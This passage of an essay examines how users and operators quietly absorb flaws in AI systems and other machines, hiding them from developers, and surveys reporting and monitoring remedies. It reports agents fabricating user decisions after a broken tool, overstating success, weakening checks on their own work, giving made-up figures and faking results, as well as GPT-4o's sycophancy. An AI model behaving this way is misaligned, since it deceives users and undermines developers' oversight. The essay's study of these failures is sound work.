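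The detectors' score is roughly the share of flagged messages that really followed a disliked answer, averaged over stricter and looser settings. Flagging messages at random would score 17.8%, and a perfect detector 100%. The best detectors that read only the user's messages scored about 33%. One of them scored 32% when it read only the assistant's answer, so the user's reaction added little.

GPT-5.1 scored 26% from the user's message alone and about 20% when it also saw the assistant's answer, barely better than chance. In one case it mistook a harmless change of subject for a complaint. Real complaints can be just as hard to recognise. After ChatGPT wrote a profile for a watch shop, one dissatisfied user replied only "SHORTER", which a satisfied user might also have written.

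The sample is small, and a better detector might find more. But Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had similar difficulties in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They labelled by hand every user message after the first in 108 conversations, then had a small OpenAI model look for the same feedback. The model found 36% of the messages they had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were false alarms.

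How often users seem to comment on bad answers also depends heavily on how a developer defines feedback. Liu and colleagues counted rewording and requests for missing information as negative feedback. By that standard, 30 of the 34 second messages in their WildChat sample contained feedback, whereas Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of under 4%.

Praise was rare and could mislead. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a model for breaking its safety rules, to encourage it to continue. Training models to produce more of what users praised and less of what they criticised gave mixed results.

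### When good ratings mislead the developer

A user who presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down states an opinion directly, but that opinion may have little to do with whether the answer was right. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were most satisfied with genuine answers but preferred made-up answers to refusals. A developer who relied on those ratings would have a reason to replace honest refusals with made-up answers.

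In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that users had rated well, then withdrew it within days because it flattered them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The company also notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

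Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which specifically measured flattery. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version, and the results suggested that they liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the model.

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the 27th, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

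Ratings, rather than workarounds, misled the developer in this case. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that users were compensating for the flattery or hiding it, and many of those in the test apparently enjoyed it. The Bureau of Ordnance worked from inaccurate failure counts, whereas OpenAI had plenty of honest opinions and drew the wrong conclusion from them.

More ratings would therefore not be enough to reveal invisible failures. If the baker likes the assistant's friendly tone and doesn't notice the salt, she may give the wrong recipe a thumbs-up, and the developer will record a success. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results looked good.

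## How misbehaviour by AI agents can be absorbed before developers see it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model chooses an action, such as editing a file or searching a database, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses the next action. When an AI assistant that only produces text gets the salt wrong, nothing happens until the baker follows the recipe. If her agent orders ten times too much flour, she has to cancel the order as well as correct the agent.

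Most of the evidence comes from coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, because programmers use them heavily and leave detailed records. Misbehaviour here includes ordinary mistakes as well as ignoring instructions, exceeding the task and misreporting the result. The table lists what can absorb misbehaviour before developers see it. "Shown" means that someone has observed the effect, "likely" that related findings suggest it, and "conjectured" that it is plausible but lacks direct evidence.

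| What absorbs the error | What the agent's developer can still see | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The user corrects the agent during the session | The correction, if anyone may read the session | Shown |
| The user deletes or repairs the work afterwards | A session that ends normally | Shown, but how much of the deleted work was faulty is unknown |
| A standing instruction prevents a repeat | The instruction, without the error behind it | Likely |
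| A deploying company's software retries or filters | Extra requests, without the reason | Conjectured |
| The developer's own instructions mask a habit of the model | The flaw at first, later mostly the masked behaviour | Conjectured |
| The model recovers from a fault in the system that runs it | Nearly normal test scores | Shown |
| The agent covers for a faulty tool | The session, if anyone examines it | Shown |

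### What users correct and what they delete

For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the service through which other companies use Anthropic's models. Claude Code's default was to ask the user to approve each action, but users could approve everything in advance. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share rises to more than 40% with experience, as gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports in a summary of the study. Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn is one request and everything the agent does in response.)

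These users seem to have stopped checking every step and started watching for problems. Anthropic cautions that part of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect people adjusting the settings to their taste. The pattern is more encouraging for developers than the one in hospitals, where expert nurses hid flaws by fixing them quickly, because the session log records when an expert interrupts an agent.

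Developers can learn little about an agent's behaviour from users' approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A long run of approvals may therefore mean that the agent was behaving well or that users weren't checking its requests.

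A fall in interventions can also have more than one cause. Gu-log reports that the average number per session among Anthropic staff dropped from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better models probably explain much of the drop, but engineers may also have trusted the agent more or written better instructions for it.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who chose to publish their work with coding agents. An AI model classified the users' messages. In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3%. People who use coding agents are therefore far more vocal than the chatbot users whose failures were mostly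 invisible.

Users also correct agents without messaging them, by deleting the agents' code. In the sessions studied, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into the versions users saved, and users deleted nearly 30% of it. Baumann and colleagues could count the deleted lines because their data linked each session to the project's version history. A developer with only the session would see the agent finish and the user leave, but not the deletions. The 30% is not an error rate, because some of the deleted code was probably sound and programmers also delete code when they abandon experiments or change their minds.

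*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions, more than a quarter of them from an earlier release of SWE-chat, to find out what happens when users do object. It found 16,118 episodes in which a user's correction or complaint showed that the agent had gone against what the user had said or meant. In 90.5% of the episodes, the user lost only effort and trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. The logs showed a resolution in only 9.3% of episodes. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the user objected, and in 3% it corrected itself unprompted.

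Tang and colleagues conclude that users absorb the harm before it spreads into the project. That is probably true, but they had no comparison group of unwatched agents, so they cannot say how many of the roughly 14,600 minor episodes would have become serious.

Their logs also omit any problem that users worked around without mentioning it, and some kinds of problem are more likely to be missing than others. Users tend to complain when an agent breaks a rule, but may fix a small coding mistake by hand. Between February 2025 and April 2026, broken rules and false reports of success made up a growing share of the episodes, while the share involving faulty code shrank. Agents may have become better at writing code, or users may have become quicker at repairing it themselves.

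### What standing instructions record

Users who keep making the same correction can add it to a file of standing instructions, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding agents read at the start of each session. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), Anthropic's documentation recommends updating the file when Claude makes the same mistake a second time.

If a baker's agent orders flour by the bag when she means kilograms, she can add "Order flour in kilograms" to its standing instructions. Her next order is right, so she has no reason to complain. The model receives that line in every later session, but the line doesn't show whether she wrote it after a mistake or just prefers kilograms.

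Most instruction files look like ordinary project notes. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues collected 2,303 of them for *Agent READMEs* (2025). In their analysis of the contents, about 76% of files covered testing, 71% covered implementation details and 68% covered the software's structure, while fewer than 15% covered security. The files tend to grow through frequent small additions.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, looked for the reasons behind 504 changes to such instructions. They judged that only 32 (6.35%) corrected an AI's errors. Yet 77 of the 99 programmers they surveyed said they changed instructions for that purpose, and 48 said they added rules only when the AI made a mistake.

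The two figures differ partly because the survey figure is a share of programmers and the file figure is a share of changes. A programmer who makes 20 changes, one of them a correction, counts as a "yes" in the survey, but only 5% of that programmer's changes in the files are corrections. The files probably also understate the errors, because a line such as "use version 4 of this library" looks the same whether the programmer planned it or added it after a failure.

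Even a very diligent user writes down only some of an agent's errors. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) recorded 118 failures, nearly all within six weeks, by agents that maintained a personal collection of documents and small programs. The record leaves out minor mistakes that came up and were fixed in conversation. Of the recorded failures, 23 led to a written rule and 38 to a technical fix, such as an automatic check. For the other 57, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi corrected the affected document and added no lasting lesson.

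A rule can also outlast the flaw that prompted it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated the conditions of five past failures and ran a newer model with and without each fix. The model finished four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure did not occur with or without the fix. But each condition was run only three times, and only one of those three tasks both tested the removal of a written rule and reached the situation the rule was meant for.

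While a rule stays in place, ordinary use cannot show whether the model still needs it. Some rules do not work, so they do not hide the flaw. For example, an older model badly overestimated how long a task would take in two runs out of three, and a rule against this made no difference.

### Retries and patches

A deploying company can catch errors automatically before its customers see them. Suppose a bakery supplier's software checks each order that an AI model drafts and, if the quantities look absurd, asks the model to try again, up to two times. If one draft in ten is bad and attempts are independent, only one order in 1,000 is still bad after three tries. The model's developer receives an average of 1.11 requests per order, earns money from the extra ones, and gets no explanation for them. How many errors companies absorb this way is unknown.

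A similar effect occurs between agents and the tools they use. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent deliberately faulty requests to commercial data services through Monid, a company that gives customers access to many such services. In 111 cases, the request broke a rule that software could check and an error message came back. Monid's own checker produced 110 of those messages, so those requests never reached the vendors, who could not have learned from them that customers were misunderstanding their products.

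Developers also work around flaws in their own models, often with a system prompt, which is text placed before every conversation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write too much. On 16 April 2026, after weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt limiting text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

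Anthropic knew about the wordiness, so the patch was more an interim fix than a hidden workaround. The danger would come later, if staff who saw only the patched product concluded that the model itself had become concise. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that this happened, and the company was also training the model to be less wordy. The episode does show that a patch can introduce a new flaw that the original tests miss.

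### The faults that Claude made up for

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that three separate technical faults made Claude's answers worse between early August and early September 2025. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality output more often than it should have. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) adds that Anthropic was running Claude on three hardware platforms.

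Anthropic's tests missed the decline in Claude's performance that users were reporting. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, quotes the company's explanation that this was "in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Claude's recoveries helped hide the problem from its developers, much as a skilled operator can hide a machine's faults by working around them.

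An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a test has 200 tasks of 20 steps each, and a fault spoils 5% of the steps. The model notices and repairs 95% of the spoiled steps, and any step it does not repair ruins the task. About 64% of the tasks will contain at least one spoiled step, but only about 5% will fail because of one. If the model used to pass 80% of the tasks, its score falls to about 76%. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size between two runs of 200 tasks, so an engineer who looked only at the score could easily miss a fault that counting spoiled steps would reveal at once.

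Privacy rules then slowed the diagnosis. To protect users, Anthropic restricts when engineers may read conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not examine some of the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults. When a user gave up without reporting a failure, it was therefore missing from the complaint count and also harder for engineers to investigate.

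Many users did complain. An unofficial summary of the company's account, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, reports that complaints jumped on 29 August, but that Anthropic had no clear way to connect online reports with recent changes to its servers. Each fault also produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the problem as resolved on 17 September. Users' silence therefore explains only part of the delay, because the designer, as with the Mark 14, also had reports it could not yet interpret.

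On 26 March 2026, Anthropic introduced a bug that made Claude Code keep discarding its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour. The agent went on working, but with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Staff missed the bug in code reviews, automated tests and their own use of the tool, partly because an unrelated display change suppressed it in most text-terminal sessions. As a result, engineers did not see it even when they tested the public version.

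None of these faults involved misconduct by the model. But a test that scores only the final result would probably also miss a harmful step that the agent or its user undid before the end.

### When the agent is the operator

An agent uses machines that other people designed, so it can be an operator too. If one of its tools is faulty, the agent can tell the user, work around the fault, or carry on as if nothing were wrong.

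Li and colleagues gave twelve AI models ordinary search tasks on live commercial databases. Some of the databases accepted only certain words but gave callers no list of them. In one search for people by job level, "vp" returned 28,417 results and "vice_president" returned none. Both searches returned a success code, so an agent that got no results could not tell whether no such people existed or the database did not recognise the term.

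Of 192 complete runs, 94 ended on an empty result. In 11 of those, the model retried with a different value before answering, and none of the retries recovered a result. The models kept guessing synonyms for a term they had never seen. With only 11 attempts, these failures are still compatible with a true recovery rate as high as 24%. The researchers chose tasks likely to cause this problem, so the results don't imply that about half of ordinary searches would fail this way.

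After an empty result, the model reported in 41% of cases that no matching records existed, and in 28% it did so without qualification. In 12% it gave a made-up figure. One model put the number of engineers at US companies at 5 to 7 million, although the database had returned nothing. Most answers included some hedge, but a hedged answer still gives the user less information about what went wrong than the agent had.

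The vendor is unlikely to learn of the problem from its own records, which would show a valid request and a successful reply. A user who believes the answer has no reason to complain. Yet the flaw was easy to repair. When Li and colleagues added the accepted words to the tool's machine-readable description, failures on the worst search field fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with Monid, whose service they used for the tests.

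In another test, the models came closer to a true workaround. A car database described its options as "used or new", although it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When users asked for certified cars, the models searched for used ones in all 23 attempts and received a plausible list of the wrong cars, with no sign of an error.

Agents also hide broken tools in real work. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) describes an agent that had to ask a user 16 questions about a planned piece of software. The tool for asking them was broken and returned 16 empty replies. The agent invented an answer to each question and saved them all as the user's decisions, in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The user noticed only because no questions had appeared on screen. If the user hadn't noticed, the tool would have seemed to work and the project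 would have followed the agent's invented answers.

Transluce, a research organisation, used an AI judge to examine 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and from its own staff. It found severe cases of agents overstating their success in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions, and of agents weakening the checks on their work without permission in 1.9%. These figures do not separate agents that covered for a broken tool from those that covered for their own failures.

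### What a lack of reports can prove

A safety case for an agent could include the argument that people have used it for months without reporting serious misbehaviour. This is like inferring that an aircraft is safe because it has landed safely, except that the developer may not know about the times when users had to recover from the agent's misbehaviour. The strength of the argument depends on how many cases of serious misbehaviour users would have reported.

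Let *N* be the number of sessions, *s* the share that contain serious misbehaviour, and *q* the chance that such a case reaches the developer as a report it recognises. The developer should then expect

*N* × *s* × *q*

reports. If it expects three, the chance of receiving none is about 5%. A developer with no reports can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only values of *s* above

3 ÷ (*N* × *q*)

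A developer with a million sessions and no reports can claim that fewer than one session in 100,000 contains serious misbehaviour only if the reporting rate *q* is at least 30%.

A case counts only if the user notices it, the user tells the developer, and the developer recognises what the report is about. If the chances of these steps are one in two, one in 20 and one in two, *q* is 1.25%. The same million sessions without a report then rule out only rates above about one in 4,200, and the developer would need 24 million such sessions to support its original claim. These chances are invented, but chatbot users give feedback so rarely that a *q* of 30% looks optimistic.

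More sessions won't help developers see misbehaviour if the reporting rate, *q*, is zero. The rate also varies with the kind of misbehaviour, and it is probably lowest for the kinds that matter most to a safety case. A user easily notices a deleted file, but an agent that weakens the checks on its own work makes its other misbehaviour harder to notice.

If Transluce's 1.8% rate held across a million sessions, 18,000 of them would contain a severe overstatement of success. If users reported none of these, the developer could wrongly conclude that the agent was honest. The rate may be quite different outside SWE-chat, which covers volunteers who work in public.

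It is conjecture that any developer gives a lack of reports this much weight, and developers do not have to wait for users to report problems. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, using methods designed to protect their privacy. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, describes a sample of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026. Neither study measured misbehaviour, since the first was about users' expertise and the second about demands on computers. But they show that developers can study sessions on a scale that the Bureau of Ordnance or a maker of infusion pumps never could.

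Some monitoring also acts before any harm occurs. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced user approval with automatic checking of an agent's actions as the default for several Claude Code plans. It found that the checker matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested. The programmer Willison pointed out that the checker would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases.

A checker of this kind could make misbehaviour easier or harder for the developer to see. Each blocked action records something the agent tried to do, even if the user never knows about it. Counting these actions gives the developer a better measure of the agent's behaviour than users' complaints could. But if the developer counts only the harm that gets past the checker, the agent will seem safer whenever the checker improves.

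Users also post incidents publicly, which can disprove a claim that nobody has seen an agent misbehave. Transluce mentions accounts of agents that faked experimental results, or that apologised for cheating and then cheated again. Such posts cannot be used to calculate how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident, and users are probably more likely to post dramatic failures than small ones they fixed in a minute.

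A single post can still be valuable if it is specific enough. When Anthropic announced its repairs in April 2026, it said that users who had sent feedback through the product or posted reproducible examples online had made it possible to find and fix the faults.

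## Ways to detect flaws that operators are covering for

Public complaints can help a developer find a fault, but most operators who cope with a flaw never mention it, so designers have to look for those flaws. The oven's manufacturer could count how often bakers turn their trays, bake a test batch without turning the trays, or make it easy and worthwhile for bakers to describe what they do.

### Counting takeovers in self-driving cars

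Companies that test self-driving cars in California usually begin with a human test driver, who takes control if the car seems about to do something dangerous. The takeover is a workaround because it leaves the flaw in the software. Under rules dating from 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies to report these takeovers, which it called disengagements, every year. The California Code of Regulations defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the driver to take over immediately.

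At first the reports seemed to show steady progress. The best company's rate fell from 195 takeovers per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). In the following year's reports, Waymo's cars averaged 29,945 miles between takeovers, or about 33 takeovers per million miles (Crowe, 2021, *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*).

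The figures for 2025 come from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, in which a campaign group used the state's data to argue that Nuro's cars were not ready for passengers:

| Company | Test miles | Takeovers | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

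The California DMV warned against ranking companies this way in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), explaining that the reports were not designed for comparisons and that companies did not have to report takeovers from commercial service. Waymo's figure for 2025 is about a third lower than for 2020, although by 2025 it was carrying paying passengers without a driver. The roads left for testing may have been harder.

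Test drivers also differ in how readily they take over. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites a survey in which drivers started 80% of takeovers, because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or they did not trust the car. Another analysis it cites found only one accident for every 178 takeovers. Some takeovers may have prevented accidents, so this ratio doesn't show that the other 177 were unnecessary.

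Companies with good scores criticised the measure too. Kyle Vogt, co-founder and technology chief of the self-driving company Cruise, argued that the measure pushed companies to test in easier places, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. He also said that drivers sometimes took over out of courtesy to other road users.

#### What would have happened without the driver

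A count of driver takeovers is more informative if someone also works out what the car would have done on its own. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles of driving, reports simulations of what would have happened if the driver had not intervened, and lists the cases that ended in contact with another road user. These simulations estimate the harm that the driver prevented, which an accident count leaves out.

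Waymo also used simulation to decide which takeovers to report to California. *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* says the company left out those where nothing bad would have happened without the takeover, and that this is probably the right approach. Drivers should take over whenever they are in doubt, and they are freer to do so if a needless takeover doesn't count against the company.

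The drawback is that the company decides what counts as harmless. Suppose a driver takes over as the car approaches a cyclist, and the simulation shows that the car would have missed the cyclist by ten centimetres. If the company reports only predicted collisions, it leaves out this takeover, although an engineer would want to know about it. The simulation also relies on an assumption about how the cyclist would have reacted.

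#### The rules in 2026

California approved new rules on 28 April 2026 that end disengagement reports. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV accepted the industry's argument that many takeovers are routine or precautionary and reveal little about safety. The DMV described the old rule as covering any switch out of autonomous mode, but the definition in the regulation is narrower.

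The California DMV's rules now require companies to report monthly on every time a test driver takes over in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or loss of performance that prevents the car from driving reliably. Companies must report these takeovers "irrespective of the results of simulations", so they can no longer leave out a failure because the simulated car came to no harm. This requirement began 120 days after the rules took effect.

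Companies must also report when a driverless test car gets stuck, and when a test car brakes hard on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Hard braking means losing at least 3 metres per second of speed, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The car can record such an event even if nobody considers it a failure.

The new reports should contain fewer irrelevant takeovers, but they may also miss more flaws. If a driver takes over early because the car has misjudged a junction, someone has to decide whether the system failed or the driver was being careful. Staff who classified infusion pump incidents had to make a similar judgment and often blamed the user. A company that kept its own records of every takeover could recheck those decisions later.

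Self-driving car companies employ remote staff who can advise a driverless car when it has trouble determining how to proceed. For his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often this happens, and all seven refused to answer. California's new reports cover remote help only for cars that are already stuck, so they will not show advice that kept a car from getting stuck.

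### Testing without the operator's help

A designer can also take away the operator's help and see what the machine does alone, as the Navy did when it fired torpedoes through nets. For an AI model, this means accepting its first answer, with no retries, corrections or prompts written by an expert.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It grouped the questions into sets of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged only 86%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%, when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

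If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97^4). Mistakes scattered across the groups would therefore explain much of the drop. If the mistakes had instead been concentrated in a few groups, with every variant in them wrong, the score would have stayed near 97%.

Users can easily hide scattered mistakes, because asking again or rewording the question often works. When Kelly and colleagues required only one success in each group of four, all five models scored 100%. A developer who measured success by whether users eventually got a good answer would see almost no problem, even though users who relied on the first answer would sometimes be wrong.

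The test can therefore catch flaws that users already work around, but only on questions that somebody thought to include. Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so 86% is not an estimate of how often the models are right in everyday use. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a test with fewer pictures might have given a different score.

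The choice of tester also affects which flaws appear. A novice is more likely to expose a confusing menu, while the fault in the Therac-25 appeared only when an experienced operator typed quickly. Some machines are too dangerous to test in real use without an operator ready to intervene. Waymo therefore used simulation to find out whether a car would hit a cyclist if the test driver did nothing.

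### Making reports safe and answered

An operator can describe a flaw that no test covers, if reporting it is safe. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached the TWA crew.

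The accident helped bring about the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it confidential reports of anything they consider unsafe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA runs it and, unlike the FAA, has no power to punish pilots. NASA's analysts sometimes call the reporter for details. They then remove the names and warn whoever can correct the problem.

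A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and sends a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years. The FAA also cannot use the report as evidence unless it concerns a crime or an accident.

The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million. NASA cautions that these numbers cannot measure how common a problem is, because some people are more willing to report than others. The number of reports gives only a minimum for how often an event happened. Immunity probably adds another bias, because a pilot who may have broken a rule has more to gain from reporting than one who coped with a confusing display without breaking any.

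Crews can report a problem to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) even if they have already solved it, because a report doesn't require an accident or damage. But the protection from punishment is weakest for workarounds that deliberately break a rule, which are common. Under a rule like the FAA's, a captain who disabled a torpedo's magnetic exploder against orders could still have been punished after reporting it.

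It is hard to say how many accidents ASRS has prevented, since flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades. The evidence that protecting people who report increases reporting is better. Denmark introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting in aviation in 2001. Its air traffic control service received 980 reports in the following year, compared with 15 in the year before, according to an account by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who worked there. Flying did not become that much more dangerous in a year, so most of the increase probably came from incidents that would previously have gone unreported.

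#### When managers visit the wards

Tucker, who had watched nurses fix problems without mentioning them, later tested with Sara Singer whether managers could find those problems by going to look. In their randomised trial, *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (2015), the selected hospitals ran an 18-month programme in which senior managers observed work on the wards, asked staff for ideas and worked with them on solutions. Fifty-six work areas took part.

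On average, the programme made performance worse. The areas that did better had started with easy problems, and so acted on more of them. Choosing the most valuable problems first did not succeed. Results were also better where a senior manager was responsible for making sure problems got solved.

The earlier inequality about reporting suggests an explanation. A visit makes it quicker to report a problem, but it also leads staff to expect action. If nothing happens, they have more evidence that reporting is useless. A few quick repairs would have the opposite effect, even if each one were worth little.

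Tucker and Singer assigned the programme to hospitals at random, but they did not randomise how each area chose its problems. Areas that solved easy problems first may already have been better run. The average result is therefore more reliable than the advice drawn from the successful areas.

A visiting manager can catch a problem that the operator has already solved, because the workaround is visible. The trial shows that finding problems is not enough, and that a manager who looks for them without the means to fix them may do harm.

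### Channels for flaws in AI

Users of AI systems have no equivalent of ASRS. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes borrowing from software security, where companies have long invited outsiders to report weaknesses. It recommends a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI models, and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in good faith and follow agreed rules. It also recommends a shared centre that would pass each report to everyone affected, because a flaw in one company's model often appears in others.

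A flaw report of this kind doesn't require anyone to have been harmed, so it could describe a problem with a known workaround. But the proposal is designed mainly for people who set out to find flaws. A baker who has corrected the salt in her recipe is unlikely to file a report, and legal protection wouldn't make her more likely to, since users already stay silent when they have nothing to fear.

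#### Duties to report incidents

Laws that require AI companies to report incidents mostly apply after serious harm. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act defines these as incidents that lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, such as ten days after the developer learns its model was involved in a death. The Act's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, uses the same definition.

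California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must notify an authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents listed in the act involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The public can also report incidents.

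The Californian law requires developers to report one kind of incident even if it causes no harm. They must report a model that deceives them to evade their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Such a case would count even if an engineer noticed the deception and stopped it in time.

Otherwise, both laws would miss most of the problems that users solve. If an agent tries to delete a hospital's records and an employee stops it, no patient is harmed, and the developer may not have to report anything. If the next employee fails to stop it, the report will describe the first serious incident but not how many people had prevented one before.

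#### Reading conversations automatically

A developer can look for these cases in its own logs, but users expect some privacy. *Clio* (2024), by Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic, describes one compromise. An AI model summarises each conversation without personal details. The system then groups similar summaries, gives each group a title, and discards groups with too few conversations or users. Analysts can then see the patterns without reading the conversations.

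This method could reveal a flaw that thousands of users work around in the same way, such as a salt quantity they keep correcting. It is much less suited to rare flaws, because the minimum group size that protects users' privacy also hides a flaw that appears in only a handful of conversations. A developer could lower the minimum, but that would reduce privacy.

The checker also has to recognise the mistake. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that their labelling may have worked partly because the labelling models were much more capable than the ones they judged. A developer checking its newest model has no stronger model in public use to judge it with, so the checker may accept the same wrong answer that the user did.

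They also report that only ten of their 100,000 conversations contained a failure with no sign of its cause, and infer that their categories have few gaps. But their labeller judged from a list of signs, so a failure that showed none of them would usually have looked like a success.

Chat logs don't show what users do after they leave the chat. A developer could ask a small random sample of users, a day later, whether they had used the answer without changes. If 80 of 1,000 replied that they had to correct it, the developer could estimate that about 8% of answers needed repair, plus or minus two percentage points. This estimate wouldn't depend on users complaining, but people who ignore the question may differ from those who answer, and users can't report mistakes they never noticed. Combining the survey with the logs by capture-recapture wouldn't recover those unnoticed mistakes either.

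### When the count becomes a target

Any of these measures can stop working if operators suffer for what it records. Starsky Robotics, which developed self-driving trucks, displayed its miles per takeover prominently on a status board, and managers told staff that the figure mattered to investors. According to the company's own account on HackerNoon, the figure improved for several weeks. Then the technology chief rode along and found that the truck still had problems. The safety driver had stopped taking over unless the truck threatened other traffic, thinking that this helped the company.

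Knowing that the company wanted a higher number was enough to change what the driver did, without any threat or intent to deceive. The change hid the truck's faults from the engineers and made the tests more dangerous.

Judging a truck by its miles per takeover can strongly reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose a truck gets into 100 doubtful situations over 10,000 miles, and five of them would end in a collision if nobody intervened. A cautious driver takes over 60 times and prevents all five collisions. A more tolerant driver takes over ten times and prevents four, so the truck has one collision. The truck averages 167 miles per takeover with the cautious driver and 1,000 with the tolerant one, so by this measure it seems about six times better with the tolerant driver.

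If a hospital manager disciplined nurses for overriding the barcode scanner, overrides would probably fall, but some nurses might start scanning spare wristbands instead, which the hospital couldn't count as it had counted overrides. Ranking programmers by how rarely they corrected an AI agent could have a similar effect if they responded by repairing its code by hand after the session.

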